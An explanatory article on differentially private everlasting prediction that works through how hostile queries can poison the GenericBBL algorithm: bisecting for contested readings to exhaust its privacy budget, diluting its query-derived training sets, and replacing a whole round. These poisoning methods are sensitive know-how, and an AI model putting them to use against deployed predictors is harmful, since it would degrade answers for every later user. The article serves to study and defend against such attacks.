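# Poisoning a learned predictor through its queries: robustness, and its trade-off with privacy

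## What is a private predictor, and why would it learn from its queries?

A predictor is a program that takes an input and outputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". It learns its rule for choosing labels from a training set of correctly labelled examples. Most predictors then stop learning, but some keep adjusting the rule based on the unlabelled inputs, or queries, that people send them. This exposes them to poisoning: an attacker can send queries chosen to distort the rule, which makes the answers worse for everyone who queries the predictor afterwards.

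A private predictor answers queries so that its answers reveal almost nothing about any single person in the training set. The simplest way to protect it from poisoned queries is to have it learn from the training set alone, but this can take a lot of data and is sometimes impossible. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023), in *Private Everlasting Prediction*, studied private predictors that must answer queries indefinitely. They proved that such a predictor, if it learns only from its training set, needs about as much data as publishing the whole prediction rule under the same privacy guarantee, which is a more demanding task. To avoid this requirement, they let the predictor learn from its queries too.

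### Learning a cut-off from examples

Suppose a disease is present exactly when the level of some substance in the blood reaches an unknown cut-off $t$. A hospital holds $n$ records, each with a reading $x$ and a correct diagnosis, which is 1 if $x \geq t$ and 0 otherwise. The hospital wants a rule for diagnosing new patients.

Learning theorists call this the problem of learning a threshold. The possible readings form the domain $X$. The possible rules, one for each value of $t$, form the concept class $C$, and the true rule $c$ is one of them. The patients who come to the hospital have readings that follow some unknown distribution $D$, the target distribution. A learner takes the $n$ records and returns a hypothesis $h$, its guess at the rule, and the error of the hypothesis is the chance that it mislabels the next patient:

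$$\mathrm{error}_D(c,h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq c(x)].$$

No learner can guarantee zero error, because its sample may be unrepresentative. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, therefore has two tolerances, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, a PAC learner must return a hypothesis with error at most $\alpha$, for any true rule in the class and any distribution $D$. The sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffices.

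Thresholds are among the easiest things to learn. The hospital can put its cut-off anywhere between the highest healthy reading and the lowest ill one in its records. The error then exceeds $\alpha$ only if no record fell into the stretch just above $t$ that holds a share $\alpha$ of the patients, or none fell into the matching stretch just below. With $n$ records, the chance of that is at most $2(1-\alpha)^n$, so 37 records are enough for an error of at most 10 per cent with a 5 per cent risk of failure. This bound does not depend on the size of the domain, so the same number of records is enough whether the laboratory reports whole numbers or twenty decimal places.

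For other concept classes the quantity that matters is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A threshold can label one reading either 0 or 1, but given two readings it can never label the lower one 1 and the higher one 0, so thresholds have VC dimension 1. Axis-parallel rectangles, halfspaces and so on have larger values. A sample of

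$$n = \frac{8\,\mathrm{VC}(C)\log(13/\alpha) + 4\log(2/\beta)}{\alpha}$$

examples suffices for any class, and up to constants and logarithms nothing smaller will do. Without privacy, then, the VC dimension settles the price of learning.

### What privacy adds to the price

The hospital's simple rule has a privacy flaw that error rates do not measure. Its cut-off is the lowest reading from any ill patient, so publishing the cut-off would reveal that patient's blood level.

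Differential privacy is the standard way to rule this out. Take two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.105, so replacing one patient's record with another can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about a tenth of its value, plus $\delta$. The $\delta$ term allows a small chance of a larger privacy loss. *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (Stemmer, 2024) points out that an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still reveal about $\delta n$ records in full, so $\delta$ should be far below $1/n$. The guarantee is called pure differential privacy when $\delta = 0$ and approximate differential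 privacy otherwise.

Later sections rely on two properties of the definition. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is equally private. The second is composition, which means that privacy losses from successive outputs add up. A mechanism therefore has a privacy budget, the total loss it may incur before its guarantee no longer holds. In the basic version, $k$ outputs with parameter $\varepsilon$ have a total loss of $k\varepsilon$. A sharper theorem reduces this to roughly $\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}\cdot\varepsilon$, which grows with the square root of the number of outputs, but it makes $\delta$ slightly larger, by $\delta'$.

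A private learner has to satisfy both the PAC condition and differential privacy, which is surprisingly hard for thresholds. *Privately Learning Thresholds* (Kaplan, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) explains the difficulty through a simpler task, the interior point problem, which is to find any value between the lowest and highest of a set of readings. If the lower half of the readings is labeled 0 and the upper half 1, a learner that returns a threshold must place it within the range of the data. So a private threshold learner of this kind can also be used to find an interior point privately. Without privacy, we could return the median. But the median is somebody's reading, and if the readings are close together in an enormous domain, a useful answer has to reveal roughly where they are.

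Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, turned this into a lower bound. For each $n$, they constructed a distribution over datasets on which every private algorithm with $n$ records fails. Each time $n$ goes up by one, the construction needs an exponentially larger domain. So $n$ records can handle a domain no larger than a tower of about $n$ exponentials, and the number of records must be at least of the order of $\log^*|X|$. The iterated logarithm, $\log^*$, is the number of times one must take the base-two logarithm of a number before the result is 1 or less.

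Their bound covered only proper learners, which must return a threshold. An improper learner may return any function, so it might have been able to hide the data better. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that it cannot. They used Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns inside any large enough structure, to find a large set of readings on which the learner behaves simply. On this set, the probability that its hypothesis labels a new reading 1 depends almost only on which gap between neighbouring examples the reading falls into. For an accurate learner, this probability must rise from below 1/3 to above 2/3 across the gaps. With $m$ examples there are only $m+1$ gaps, so the probability must jump by order $1/m$ between some two adjacent gaps. Moving the example at that jump moves the jump too, so the output carries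 information about the example's position. But privacy requires the outputs for all its possible positions to stay close to one another. Both conditions can hold for at most about $2^{m^2}$ positions (up to logarithmic factors in the exponent), which limits the size of the set and, through Ramsey's theorem, the size of the whole domain.

Every private learner for thresholds, proper or not, needs on the order of $\log^*|X|$ examples. Over an infinite domain, such as the real line, no number of examples is enough. Pure differential privacy requires even more, on the order of $\log|X|$. Alon and colleagues had to assume that $\delta$ is smaller than about $1/(m^2\log m)$. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) relaxes this to a constant over $m$, which leaves little room to avoid the bound by choosing a larger $\delta$.

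If the hospital stores readings as 64-bit numbers, $\log^*|X|$ is 5, and it would still be 5 for a domain of $2^{65536}$ points. An algorithm by Edith Cohen and colleagues nearly matches the lower bound, so the number of examples it needs also grows very slowly with the size of the domain. For a single threshold on a real computer, the impossibility therefore matters more in theory than in practice. Richer classes need more examples. Dharangutte and Sanyal prove that axis-parallel boxes in $d$ dimensions, on a grid with $N$ points per side, need about $d\log^* N$ examples, where the earlier bound was only $d + \log^* N$.

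Nobody knows exactly how many examples private learning needs for concept classes in general. The number depends in part on the Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that receives its examples one at a time. This dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension, and it is infinite for thresholds over an infinite domain. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) lowers the general upper bound to about $d\log d$ examples for Littlestone dimension $d$, but leaves open whether a polynomial in the VC dimension and $\log^* d$ would be enough. Thresholds show that the number cannot be bounded in terms of the VC dimension alone.

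### Hiding the rule behind an interface

All of these lower bounds concern a learner that releases its hypothesis, but many organisations only answer queries. A credit bureau answers enquiries through an electronic interface, and a company with a model in the cloud lets customers send inputs and get labels back. In *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, Dwork and Feldman (2018) asked whether privacy is easier to achieve when only the answers have to be private. Keeping the model behind an interface does not by itself protect the training data. They cite attacks on the prediction services of Amazon and Google in which outsiders with only query access determined whether a given person's record was in the training data. The answers therefore need a guarantee of their own. Dwork and Feldman's definition requires the whole exchange between the interface and any questioner to be differentially private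 with respect to the training set, however the questioner chooses its queries.

They concentrated on the case of a single query, where a simple construction works for every concept class. Split the training set at random into $r$ separate chunks. Train an ordinary, non-private model on each. When the query $x$ arrives, let every model vote, and let $v$ be the number of votes for 1 minus the number for 0. Answer 1 with probability

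$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon v/2}}{1+e^{\varepsilon v/2}}$$

and 0 otherwise. One patient's record sits in one chunk and can flip one vote. That changes $v$ by at most 2 and the probability of either answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is exactly what pure differential privacy requires.

The answers are also accurate, because models that are all nearly right mostly agree. Dwork and Feldman need $r = 6\ln(4/\alpha)/\varepsilon$ chunks, or 222 for $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$. When a patient's reading is far from the cut-off, the vote is unanimous, and the random step returns the wrong label about once in 66,000 times. When the vote is two to one, it returns the wrong label about 2.4 per cent of the time. If the reading is so close to the cut-off that the models split evenly, both labels are equally likely, but few patients have such readings if the models are good.

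The total no longer depends on the size of the domain. It is about $\mathrm{VC}(C)/(\varepsilon\alpha)$ examples up to logarithmic factors, and Dwork and Feldman prove that no method does substantially better in the worst case. This is still a lot of data compared with 37 records. In the hospital's case, the generic method needs roughly 81,000 because each of the 222 models has to be several times more accurate than the final answer. For thresholds, Dwork and Feldman also give a tailored method that needs about 3,600 for similar settings, with a guarantee on the average error. It sorts the records, starts from even odds, goes through the readings below $x$, and raises or lowers the odds by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon}$ at each diagnosis. The odds always stay within a fixed band around even, so no stretch of the data can push the prediction too close to certainty.

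A useful service has to answer many queries. The obvious way to answer $T$ of them is to repeat the procedure and use composition to account for the total privacy loss. Each answer may then use only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$ of the budget. The number of chunks is inversely proportional to that share, so the training set has to grow to about $\mathrm{VC}(C)\cdot\sqrt{T}$. For a total budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ and ten thousand queries, each answer gets about 0.0019, and the hospital needs some 11,600 chunks, compared with 23 for a single query. The hospital can make the budget last longer, though not indefinitely, by using mechanisms that consume almost none of it when the vote is lopsided and draw on it only for contested queries, those on which the votes give no clear answer.

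Stemmer notes that this approach can answer a number of queries at most quadratic in the size of the training set, and he thinks this has hindered the acceptance of private prediction as an alternative to private learning. A privately learned rule, once released, can label any number of points without further privacy loss, because labeling them is post-processing. The practitioners' guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) also notes that private prediction methods come with an inference budget. It cites an empirical comparison by Laurens van der Maaten and Awni Hannun in which private training often gave better accuracy for the same privacy when many predictions were needed.

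### Why the training set runs out

The square root comes from one particular method, but Naor and colleagues showed that no method that learns from the training set alone can keep answering queries forever from a modest training set.

If a predictor never changes its hypothesis and its domain is finite, an attacker can recover the complete rule by querying every point and recording the answers. Since the answers are private, the rule recovered from them is private too. The predictor has in effect published a privately learned hypothesis, so it needs at least as many examples as private learning does, even though it only answers queries.

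A predictor could try to dodge this by changing its hypothesis from round to round. Let it do so in any way it likes, with fresh random choices each time, as long as the changes do not depend on the queries. It then has a sequence of hypotheses $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ that Naor and colleagues treat as a function of the training set and randomness only. Their Theorem 3.3 shows how to build a private learner out of such a predictor:

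1. Run the predictor for about $|X|\log|X|\log(1/\beta)$ rounds. In each round, pick a point of the domain uniformly at random, send it as the query, and note the answer next to that point.
2. After that many rounds, every point has at least one answer next to it, except with probability about $\beta$. (This is the collector's problem of how many packets one must buy to own every card.)
3. For each point, choose one of its noted answers at random. These choices together define a hypothesis $h$ on the whole domain.

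The patchwork $h$ may differ from every one of the predictor's hypotheses, but its label at each point is equally likely to come from any round. Its expected error is therefore the average of their errors, which is at most $\alpha$ if each hypothesis has error at most $\alpha$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that $h$ has error above $8\alpha$ is at most 1/8. To raise the probability of success, Naor and colleagues repeat the procedure on about $104\ln(1/\beta)$ independent training sets and take a majority vote among the resulting hypotheses, which has error at most $24\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$. The constants are loose, and the statement is useful only for small $\alpha$, but this does not matter for a bound on how the sample size grows. The procedure preserves privacy because everything after the training step is post-processing.

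So an endless private predictor with $n$ training examples yields a private learner with about $n\log(1/\beta)$ examples, and impossibility results for private learners also apply to the predictor. For thresholds, the predictor needs on the order of $\log^*|X|$ examples. This relies on Alon and colleagues having covered improper learners, because a hypothesis assembled from random answers will hardly ever be a threshold. The reduction needs a finite domain because it queries the predictor at every point, but the conclusion extends to thresholds on the whole real line. A predictor for those would also have to work on every finite set of readings, however large, and no fixed $n$ is enough to meet the lower bounds for all of these sets.

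The proof also shows that a predictor can get below the lower bound by relying on queries from the right distribution. The reduction draws its queries uniformly from the domain, so they may look nothing like the hospital's patients. A predictor that does not learn from its queries stays accurate anyway. If it does learn from them, many uniformly random points may well spoil its hypotheses, and the answers that the reduction collects are then useless. Relying on the query distribution also makes the predictor possible to poison.

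Naor and colleagues mention that new information could also come from fresh labelled or unlabelled examples, supplied over the predictor's lifetime and protected in the same way. They remark that their construction adapts easily to fresh unlabelled samples, which "might be beneficial to avoid poisoning attacks via the queries". But someone would have to keep gathering those samples, whereas queries arrive anyway, and if they come from $D$ they are the data that the predictor lacks. A new patient's reading has no diagnosis attached, but it shows where patients' readings lie, and the models trained so far can supply a label that is probably right. In outline, the algorithm of Naor and colleagues turns each batch of queries into the training set for the next batch.

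Using unlabelled queries in this way was not entirely new. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier bounds that Anupama Nandi and Raef Bassily had already removed the dependence on $T$ for queries drawn from $D$, using techniques from semi-supervised learning and about $\mathrm{VC}(C)^{1.5}$ labelled examples. They protected only the training set, but a predictor that learns from its queries also has to protect the people who submit them.

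### Private everlasting prediction

When a patient asks the hospital's predictor about her own reading, the predictor uses her query to update its rule. Later answers depend on the updated rule, so someone who studies them might work out what she asked. The older definition of private prediction covers only the training set, so it doesn't protect her query. Naor and colleagues therefore wrote a new definition for what they call private everlasting prediction (PEP).

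The predictor receives $n$ labelled examples and chooses a hypothesis $h_0$. In round $r$ it receives a query, answers it with $h_{r-1}$, and then chooses a new hypothesis $h_r$. A query can influence later answers, but not the choice of the hypothesis that answers it. The predictor never releases its hypotheses.

The accuracy condition is a PAC guarantee stretched over an unlimited number of rounds. If the training examples and all the queries are independent draws from $D$, and the training labels are correct, then

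$$\Pr[\,\exists r \geq 0 : \mathrm{error}_D(c,h_r) > \alpha\,] \leq \beta.$$

This condition is stronger than a bound on the average error. With probability $1-\beta$, the hypothesis in use has error at most $\alpha$ in every round. A predictor that learned from its own answers and let small mistakes accumulate until its error exceeded $\alpha$ would fail the condition. Individual answers may still be wrong, at a rate of up to $\alpha$.

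The privacy condition takes the form of a game between the predictor and an attacker, played with a hidden bit $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

1. The attacker writes down two training sets, which are either identical or differ in one example. The predictor trains on set number $b$.
2. In each round the attacker submits a pair of queries, and the predictor receives query number $b$ of the pair. As long as the two are the same, the attacker sees the answer, and can use it in choosing the next pair.
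3. Once in the whole game, and only if the two training sets were identical, the attacker may submit a pair of different queries. The predictor answers and updates itself as usual, but the attacker does not see this answer.
4. The game goes on for $t$ rounds. The attacker's view consists of its own random choices and all the answers it has seen.

The predictor is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if, for every attacker and every $t$, the view when $b=0$ and the view when $b=1$ satisfy the inequality of differential privacy in both directions. The two runs differ in only one training example or one query. The attacker knows everything else because it chose it, but it can still learn almost nothing about whether $b$ is 0 or 1.

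The hidden answer in step 3 can look like a convenient exemption, but without it the definition would be useless. Suppose that the attacker submits one reading far below the cut-off and one far above it, and gets to see the answer. An accurate predictor will answer 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the attacker knows $b$ at once. Only a predictor whose answers barely depend on the question could pass such a test. Nor does the exemption give away much in practice. The answer to a query goes to the person who asked, and she knows what she asked. What the game protects is her query against everybody else, even if all the other users pool their answers and chose their own queries for the purpose. Naor and colleagues relate this to an earlier notion, joint differential privacy, in which the outputs that all the other participants see must together protect each participant's input. There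 the inputs are fixed in advance; here each query may depend on previous answers. (Stemmer's version of the game differs in a detail: the alternative to the challenged query is no query at all, and the alternative to a training example is its absence.)

Naor and colleagues prove that every concept class of finite VC dimension has a private everlasting predictor, with an initial training set of about $\mathrm{VC}(C)^2$ examples when the other parameters stay fixed. For thresholds, this number is constant on both a finite grid and the real line. Private learning of thresholds needs more examples as the grid grows and is impossible on the real line. Private prediction can also be faster than private learning. Their general algorithm is slow, but it runs efficiently for thresholds and for an "encrypted" variant of thresholds that, under plausible cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm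 can learn privately in the ordinary sense.

The definition's privacy and accuracy conditions make very different assumptions about the queries. The privacy game does not restrict them, so the attacker may choose each query based on earlier answers, and it need not resemble any patient the hospital has seen. The accuracy condition applies only when every query is drawn from $D$. If a single user sends queries chosen to mislead the predictor, the privacy guarantee still holds, but the accuracy guarantee is lost for all users, including patients who arrive years later with ordinary readings. Stemmer, who later proposed a robust version of the definition, warned that a few out-of-distribution queries might contaminate the predictor so badly that it becomes useless even for later queries from the right distribution.

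## How can a few hostile queries ruin later answers?

Hostile queries can damage a private everlasting predictor in two ways. They can use up its privacy budget, after which it stops answering anyone, or they can crowd legitimate queries out of its next training set, after which it answers with a worse rule. GenericBBL, the general algorithm of Naor and colleagues, is vulnerable to both. The attacks on it described here are calculations from its published parameters, not reported incidents, whereas researchers have carried out attacks on neural networks.

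### How GenericBBL turns queries into training data

GenericBBL works in rounds. Round $i$ begins with a labelled set $S_i$ and an error target $\alpha_i$. In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, each round has five steps:

1. Split $S_i$ into $m_i$ chunks, each large enough to learn the concept class with error $\alpha_i$.
2. Train an ordinary, non-private model on each chunk.
3. Answer the next $R_i$ queries by a noisy majority vote among the models.
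4. Take a random sample of those queries, throw away the answers, and relabel the sample with a single rule from the concept class. A procedure called LabelBoost chooses the rule.
5. Use relabelled queries as the next training set, $S_{i+1}$, halve the error target, and start again.

The first set, $S_1$, is a random part of the hospital's own records. Every later set contains just queries, so after the first round the records affect the predictor only through the labels LabelBoost gave to the queries.

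The error target starts at $\alpha/2$ and halves each round. The rule that labels one training set may differ slightly from the rule that labelled the previous one, and the halving keeps these differences from adding up to more than $\alpha$, however many rounds there are. The vote adds some error, which brings the final guarantee to $6\alpha$. A smaller target requires larger chunks and more of them. By the published formulas, the training set grows more than eightfold from each round to the next. The number of queries in a round grows by the same factor, because it is always $25{,}600/\varepsilon$ times the size of $S_i$.

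Naor and colleagues decided against the simpler option of keeping the predictor's answers as labels for the next round, because the answers may not fit any rule in the concept class and because a majority can be wrong more often than its members. Suppose three models each misdiagnose 2 per cent of patients, and each pair has a different 1 per cent that both get wrong. The majority is then wrong about all three groups, or 3 per cent of patients. If the error grew by half every round, ten rounds would multiply it by nearly 58.

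### Why only contested queries use up the budget

When a query $x$ arrives, GenericBBL computes the share of models that vote 1. As in Dwork and Feldman's vote, one training record affects only one model, so changing it moves the share by at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of models. The simplest private vote adds random noise to the share and answers 1 if the result is at least one half. But every answer then uses some of the privacy budget, which runs out after about $\varepsilon^2 m^2$ queries.

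To answer more, GenericBBL uses BetweenThresholds, a mechanism that Mark Bun, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman introduced in *Make Up Your Mind* (2016). It has two thresholds, $t_\ell$ just below one half and $t_u$ just above. Before the first query, it draws a random number $\mu$ and moves the thresholds to $t_\ell + \mu$ and $t_u - \mu$. For each query it adds fresh noise to the share of votes and compares the result with the thresholds:

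- Below the lower threshold, the outcome is "low" and the predictor answers 0.
- Above the upper threshold, the outcome is "high" and the predictor answers 1.
- Between the two, the query is contested. GenericBBL answers 1 and restarts the mechanism with a new $\mu$.

All the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Its scale is $2/(\varepsilon m)$ for $\mu$ and $6/(\varepsilon m)$ for the individual queries.

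Clear answers cause little privacy loss. Suppose that someone replaces one training record, which moves the share for every query by up to $1/m$. If $\mu$ were also larger by $1/m$, the lower threshold would rise by that amount and the upper one would fall by it, so every "low" outcome would still be low and every "high" outcome still high. Under the Laplace distribution, the two values of $\mu$ differ in likelihood by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The same change in $\mu$ works for all the clear answers at once, so this bound does not grow with their number.

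It does not cover a contested answer. Raising $\mu$ narrows the band between the thresholds, and the noisy share must fall inside that band for a contested answer. The mechanism therefore needs a further privacy allowance for each contested answer, and a fresh start after it. This is the sparse vector technique, which answers many queries but uses privacy budget only for the rare ones that trigger an alarm. Yan states that, for voting predictors in general, $v$ contested answers give a total loss of the order of $\sqrt{v\ln(1/\delta)}\cdot\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of clear answers.

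In round $i$ of GenericBBL, the thresholds are $\frac12-\alpha_i$ and $\frac12+\alpha_i$. If only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the queries is contested, the budget lasts for about $\varepsilon^2m^2/\alpha$ queries instead of $\varepsilon^2m^2$. With $\alpha = 0.002$, that is 500 times as many. This increase depends on the models agreeing about almost every query, and Naor and colleagues could prove such agreement only for legitimate queries.

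Naor and colleagues first show that, with high probability, at least 15 in 16 of the models are good, meaning that their error is at most $\alpha_i$. In the worst case, the remaining sixteenth are wrong about every patient. For an eighth of all the models to be wrong about a patient, another sixteenth must then come from the good models. Each good model is wrong about at most a share $\alpha_i$ of patients, so this can happen for at most a share $15\alpha_i$ of patients. Every other patient gets a majority of more than seven to one, which the noise is very unlikely to turn into a contested result. After allowing for the chance that the noise or the training goes badly, they bound the contested share of legitimate queries by $32\alpha_i$.

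### Exhausting the budget

GenericBBL sets aside enough budget in each round for twice that share, or

$$c_i = 64\,\alpha_i R_i$$

contested answers out of $R_i$. If the count reaches $c_i$, the algorithm halts and fails. With legitimate queries this almost never happens. But the privacy guarantee has to hold for any queries at all, so the algorithm cannot simply continue when someone sends too many contested ones.

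The allowance shrinks because $\alpha_i$ halves in every round. For $\alpha = 0.002$, which corresponds to a final error of at most 1.2 per cent, the first four rounds look like this:

| Round | Error target $\alpha_i$ | Contested share that halts the predictor | Queries in the round (round 1 = 1) | Contested queries needed (round 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 6.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 3.2% | more than 8 | more than 4 |
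| 3 | 0.00025 | 1.6% | more than 64 | more than 16 |
| 4 | 0.000125 | 0.8% | more than 512 | more than 64 |

An attacker who can make 1 per cent of all queries contested first exceeds the allowance in the fourth round. At 0.1 per cent, this happens in about the seventh or eighth round. Any fixed share, however small, eventually exceeds the allowance, because the allowance tends to zero along with the error target.

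Contested queries are easy to find in the hospital's case. Each model is a cut-off and votes 1 on every reading at or above it, so the share of votes for 1 is the share of cut-offs at or below the reading. This share rises from 0 to 1 across the range of the cut-offs and passes one half at the median. In the first round of the example, ignoring the noise, a reading is contested if it falls between the 49.9th and 50.1st percentiles of the cut-offs.

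That target is narrow, but an attacker can find it by bisection. They ask about a reading in the middle of the range, move lower if the answer is 1 and higher if it is 0, and repeat. If the readings are 64-bit numbers, about 64 queries lead to the point where the answers switch. Readings just above that point are contested, since GenericBBL answers 1 to contested queries. Even at the switch, where noise makes the answers vary, about half of repeated queries count as contested. Differential privacy does not prevent this search, and could hardly do so, because anyone allowed to ask an accurate predictor about any reading can learn roughly where its cut-off lies.

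The attacker can then send the same reading over and over. BetweenThresholds draws fresh noise for each query, and GenericBBL counts every repetition, so one reading is enough to use up the whole allowance for a round. Storing the first answer and repeating it would not help much, because the attacker could switch to any other reading between the same two neighbouring cut-offs, which would split the models the same way. Filtering out strange inputs would not help either, because ordinary borderline patients also have readings close to the cut-off.

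The attack has two limits. First, it needs a reading that splits the models almost evenly, and there may be none if the laboratory reports only whole numbers and all the cut-offs fall between the same two consecutive numbers. Second, the attacker has to search for a new reading in each round, because the predictor learns from the attack. If a single reading makes up 1 per cent of the queries in round three, almost every chunk in round four will contain it, always with the same label, so the models will agree about it. An attacker with 1 per cent of the traffic therefore has no reason to act before round four, when repeating a reading for one round is enough.

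"A few" means a small share of the traffic, not a small number of queries. Halting round four takes more than four times as many hostile queries as there are queries of any kind in round one. An attacker who can send only a fixed number of queries per round therefore becomes less dangerous over time, but one who controls a fixed share of the traffic eventually succeeds. The query counts in the May 2023 version are also far larger than any real service would handle. For thresholds with $\alpha = 0.002$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, the published constants make the first round last for more than $10^{31}$ queries. Those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would need much smaller ones. The weakness would remain in any version that budgets for a small share of contested queries and stops when they exceed it.

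This can also happen without an attacker. If doctors diagnose the obvious cases themselves and ask the predictor only about patients they are unsure of, they send it the borderline readings on which its models disagree. The predictor would then halt for everyone. Restarting it on the same records would further reduce the privacy of the people in them, so a hospital would need new labelled records to keep the original privacy guarantee.

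Naor and colleagues changed the algorithm for the version they presented at NeurIPS later in 2023. In that version, GenericBBL adds noise to every vote and never halts. It budgets for every query as if it were contested, so no sequence of queries can exhaust it. Its training set grows with $1/\alpha^2$, rather than with $1/\alpha^3$ as in the May 2023 version's formula. BetweenThresholds is only an optional improvement, which would reduce the growth to $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.002$, that would shrink the training set by a further factor of roughly 500, ignoring constants and logarithms, but Naor and colleagues warn that adversarial queries can make the mechanism use up the budget for a round.

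In the conference version, Naor and colleagues also note that halting after an exact number of contested queries weakens privacy, because it reveals that the last query was contested. They suggest deciding when to stop with a private counter, which keeps a noisy running total. This hides which query triggered the stop but doesn't prevent an attacker from causing one.

### How LabelBoost chooses the next labels

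A predictor that never runs out of budget still has to learn from its queries, which gives an attacker another way to attack it. The possible damage depends on how the queries get their labels.

Amos Beimel, Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer developed LabelBoost in *Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (2014), for learners that have many examples but few labels. *Private Component-by-Component Learning* (2026) reuses the procedure and its privacy analysis. LabelBoost receives a labelled set $S$ and a set $U$ of unlabelled points, which in GenericBBL are a sample of the round's queries. It lists every way a rule from the concept class could label all these points, and keeps one rule for each. For thresholds the list is short, because $k$ distinct points leave only $k+1$ places for a cut-off. For richer classes the list can be so long that the algorithm becomes impractical.

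LabelBoost then picks one rule from the list at random, with probability proportional to $e^{q/2}$, where $q$ is the number of examples in $S$ that the rule labels correctly. A rule with ten more mistakes than another is about 148 times less likely to be picked. Finally, the procedure relabels all the points, old and new, with the chosen rule.

The list depends heavily on the exact points, so publishing the chosen rule could reveal some of them. GenericBBL never publishes it, and passes the relabelled points to steps that are themselves private. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer proved that if these later steps are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private, the combination is $(\varepsilon+3,\,4e\delta)$-private. An extra privacy loss of 3 is large, so GenericBBL compensates by sampling. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it passes only about one query in 151 to LabelBoost, so any single query probably plays no part in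 the next round. But sampling does not reduce the share of hostile queries, so if they made up 90 per cent of the round, they will make up about 90 per cent of the sample.

It might seem that hostile queries would also lead LabelBoost to choose a bad rule. The lemma on its accuracy requires that some rule in the class labels $S$ perfectly, and that there are not too many unlabelled points:

$$|U| \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathrm{VC}(C)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha|S|}{2\,\mathrm{VC}(C)}\right) - |S|.$$

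The chosen rule then has error at most $\alpha$ on $S$, with probability at least $1-\beta$. The lemma holds even if an attacker chose every unlabelled point in $U$, because its proof is a counting argument. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result, the list contains at most $\beta e^{\alpha|S|/2}$ rules. At least one of them makes no mistakes on $S$, and any rule with error above $\alpha$ is less likely to be chosen than that one by a factor of at least $e^{\alpha|S|/2}$. The chance of choosing a rule with error above $\alpha$ is therefore at most $\beta$.

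But the lemma bounds the error on $S$, the previous training set, whereas the hospital cares about the error on its patients. Naor and colleagues get from one to the other in a separate step of their proof, which does assume that the points in $S_i$ are independent draws from the target distribution $D$. This holds for $S_1$ whatever the attacker does, because its points come from the hospital's records. So the rule that labels the queries of round one, including the hostile ones, is accurate on $D$. The attacker can choose only which readings go into the next training set, not their labels, but from the second round on this is enough to break the assumption.

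### Diluting the training set

Suppose that a share $\gamma$ of the new training set consists of legitimate queries and that the rest come from some other distribution $Q$. The models learn to do well on the mixture $M$ of the two, and their error on it is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{error}_M = \gamma\cdot\mathrm{error}_D + (1-\gamma)\cdot\mathrm{error}_Q.$$

If the error on the mixture is at most $\alpha$, the error on $D$ can be as large as $\alpha/\gamma$. This happens when the models make no mistakes on the hostile queries, so all their errors are on patients.

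An attacker can bring this about by sending readings that are easy to classify. Suppose that each chunk contains 37 labelled readings, and that each model puts its cut-off at the lowest ill reading in its chunk, as the hospital's simple rule did. If all the readings are legitimate, the median cut-off of many models is slightly too high, and the majority vote misses about 1.9 per cent of patients. If nine out of ten readings are instead hostile and extremely low, those readings all get the correct label, 0, but give the models no information about where illness begins. Each chunk then has only three or four useful readings, and the majority vote misses about 19 per cent of patients (provided that at least that many are ill). The error grows by a factor of exactly $1/\gamma = 10$.

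Dilution takes many more hostile queries than exhaustion does. If 1 per cent of the queries are hostile, GenericBBL's guarantee of 1.2 per cent error rises to about 1.21 per cent. If half are hostile, it rises to 2.4 per cent, and if nine tenths are, to 12 per cent. The predictor also does not keep getting worse under a constant level of dilution. The error target still halves in each round, so the differences between successive labelling rules still add up to only about $\alpha/\gamma$.

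Stemmer gives two reasons why a robust version of GenericBBL needs more data. Hostile queries remove the saving from BetweenThresholds, because the models may no longer agree about most queries. Also, only a share $\gamma$ of the answered queries is useful as new training data.

### Replacing a whole round

The bound $\alpha/\gamma$ is not useful when $\gamma$ is close to zero. An attacker who controls the traffic for a whole round can push $\gamma$ that low, and the damage lasts.

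Suppose the attacker sends the same very low reading as every query in round one. The answers in that round are all correct, because the models learned from the hospital's records. LabelBoost gives the reading its correct label, 0. The training set for round two then consists of copies of a single healthy reading, which shows only that the cut-off is somewhere higher.

In round two, the attacker leaves and real patients arrive. If a model trained without any ill readings classifies everyone as healthy, every ill patient gets the wrong answer. Because the models all agree, no query is contested and the algorithm does not detect a problem.

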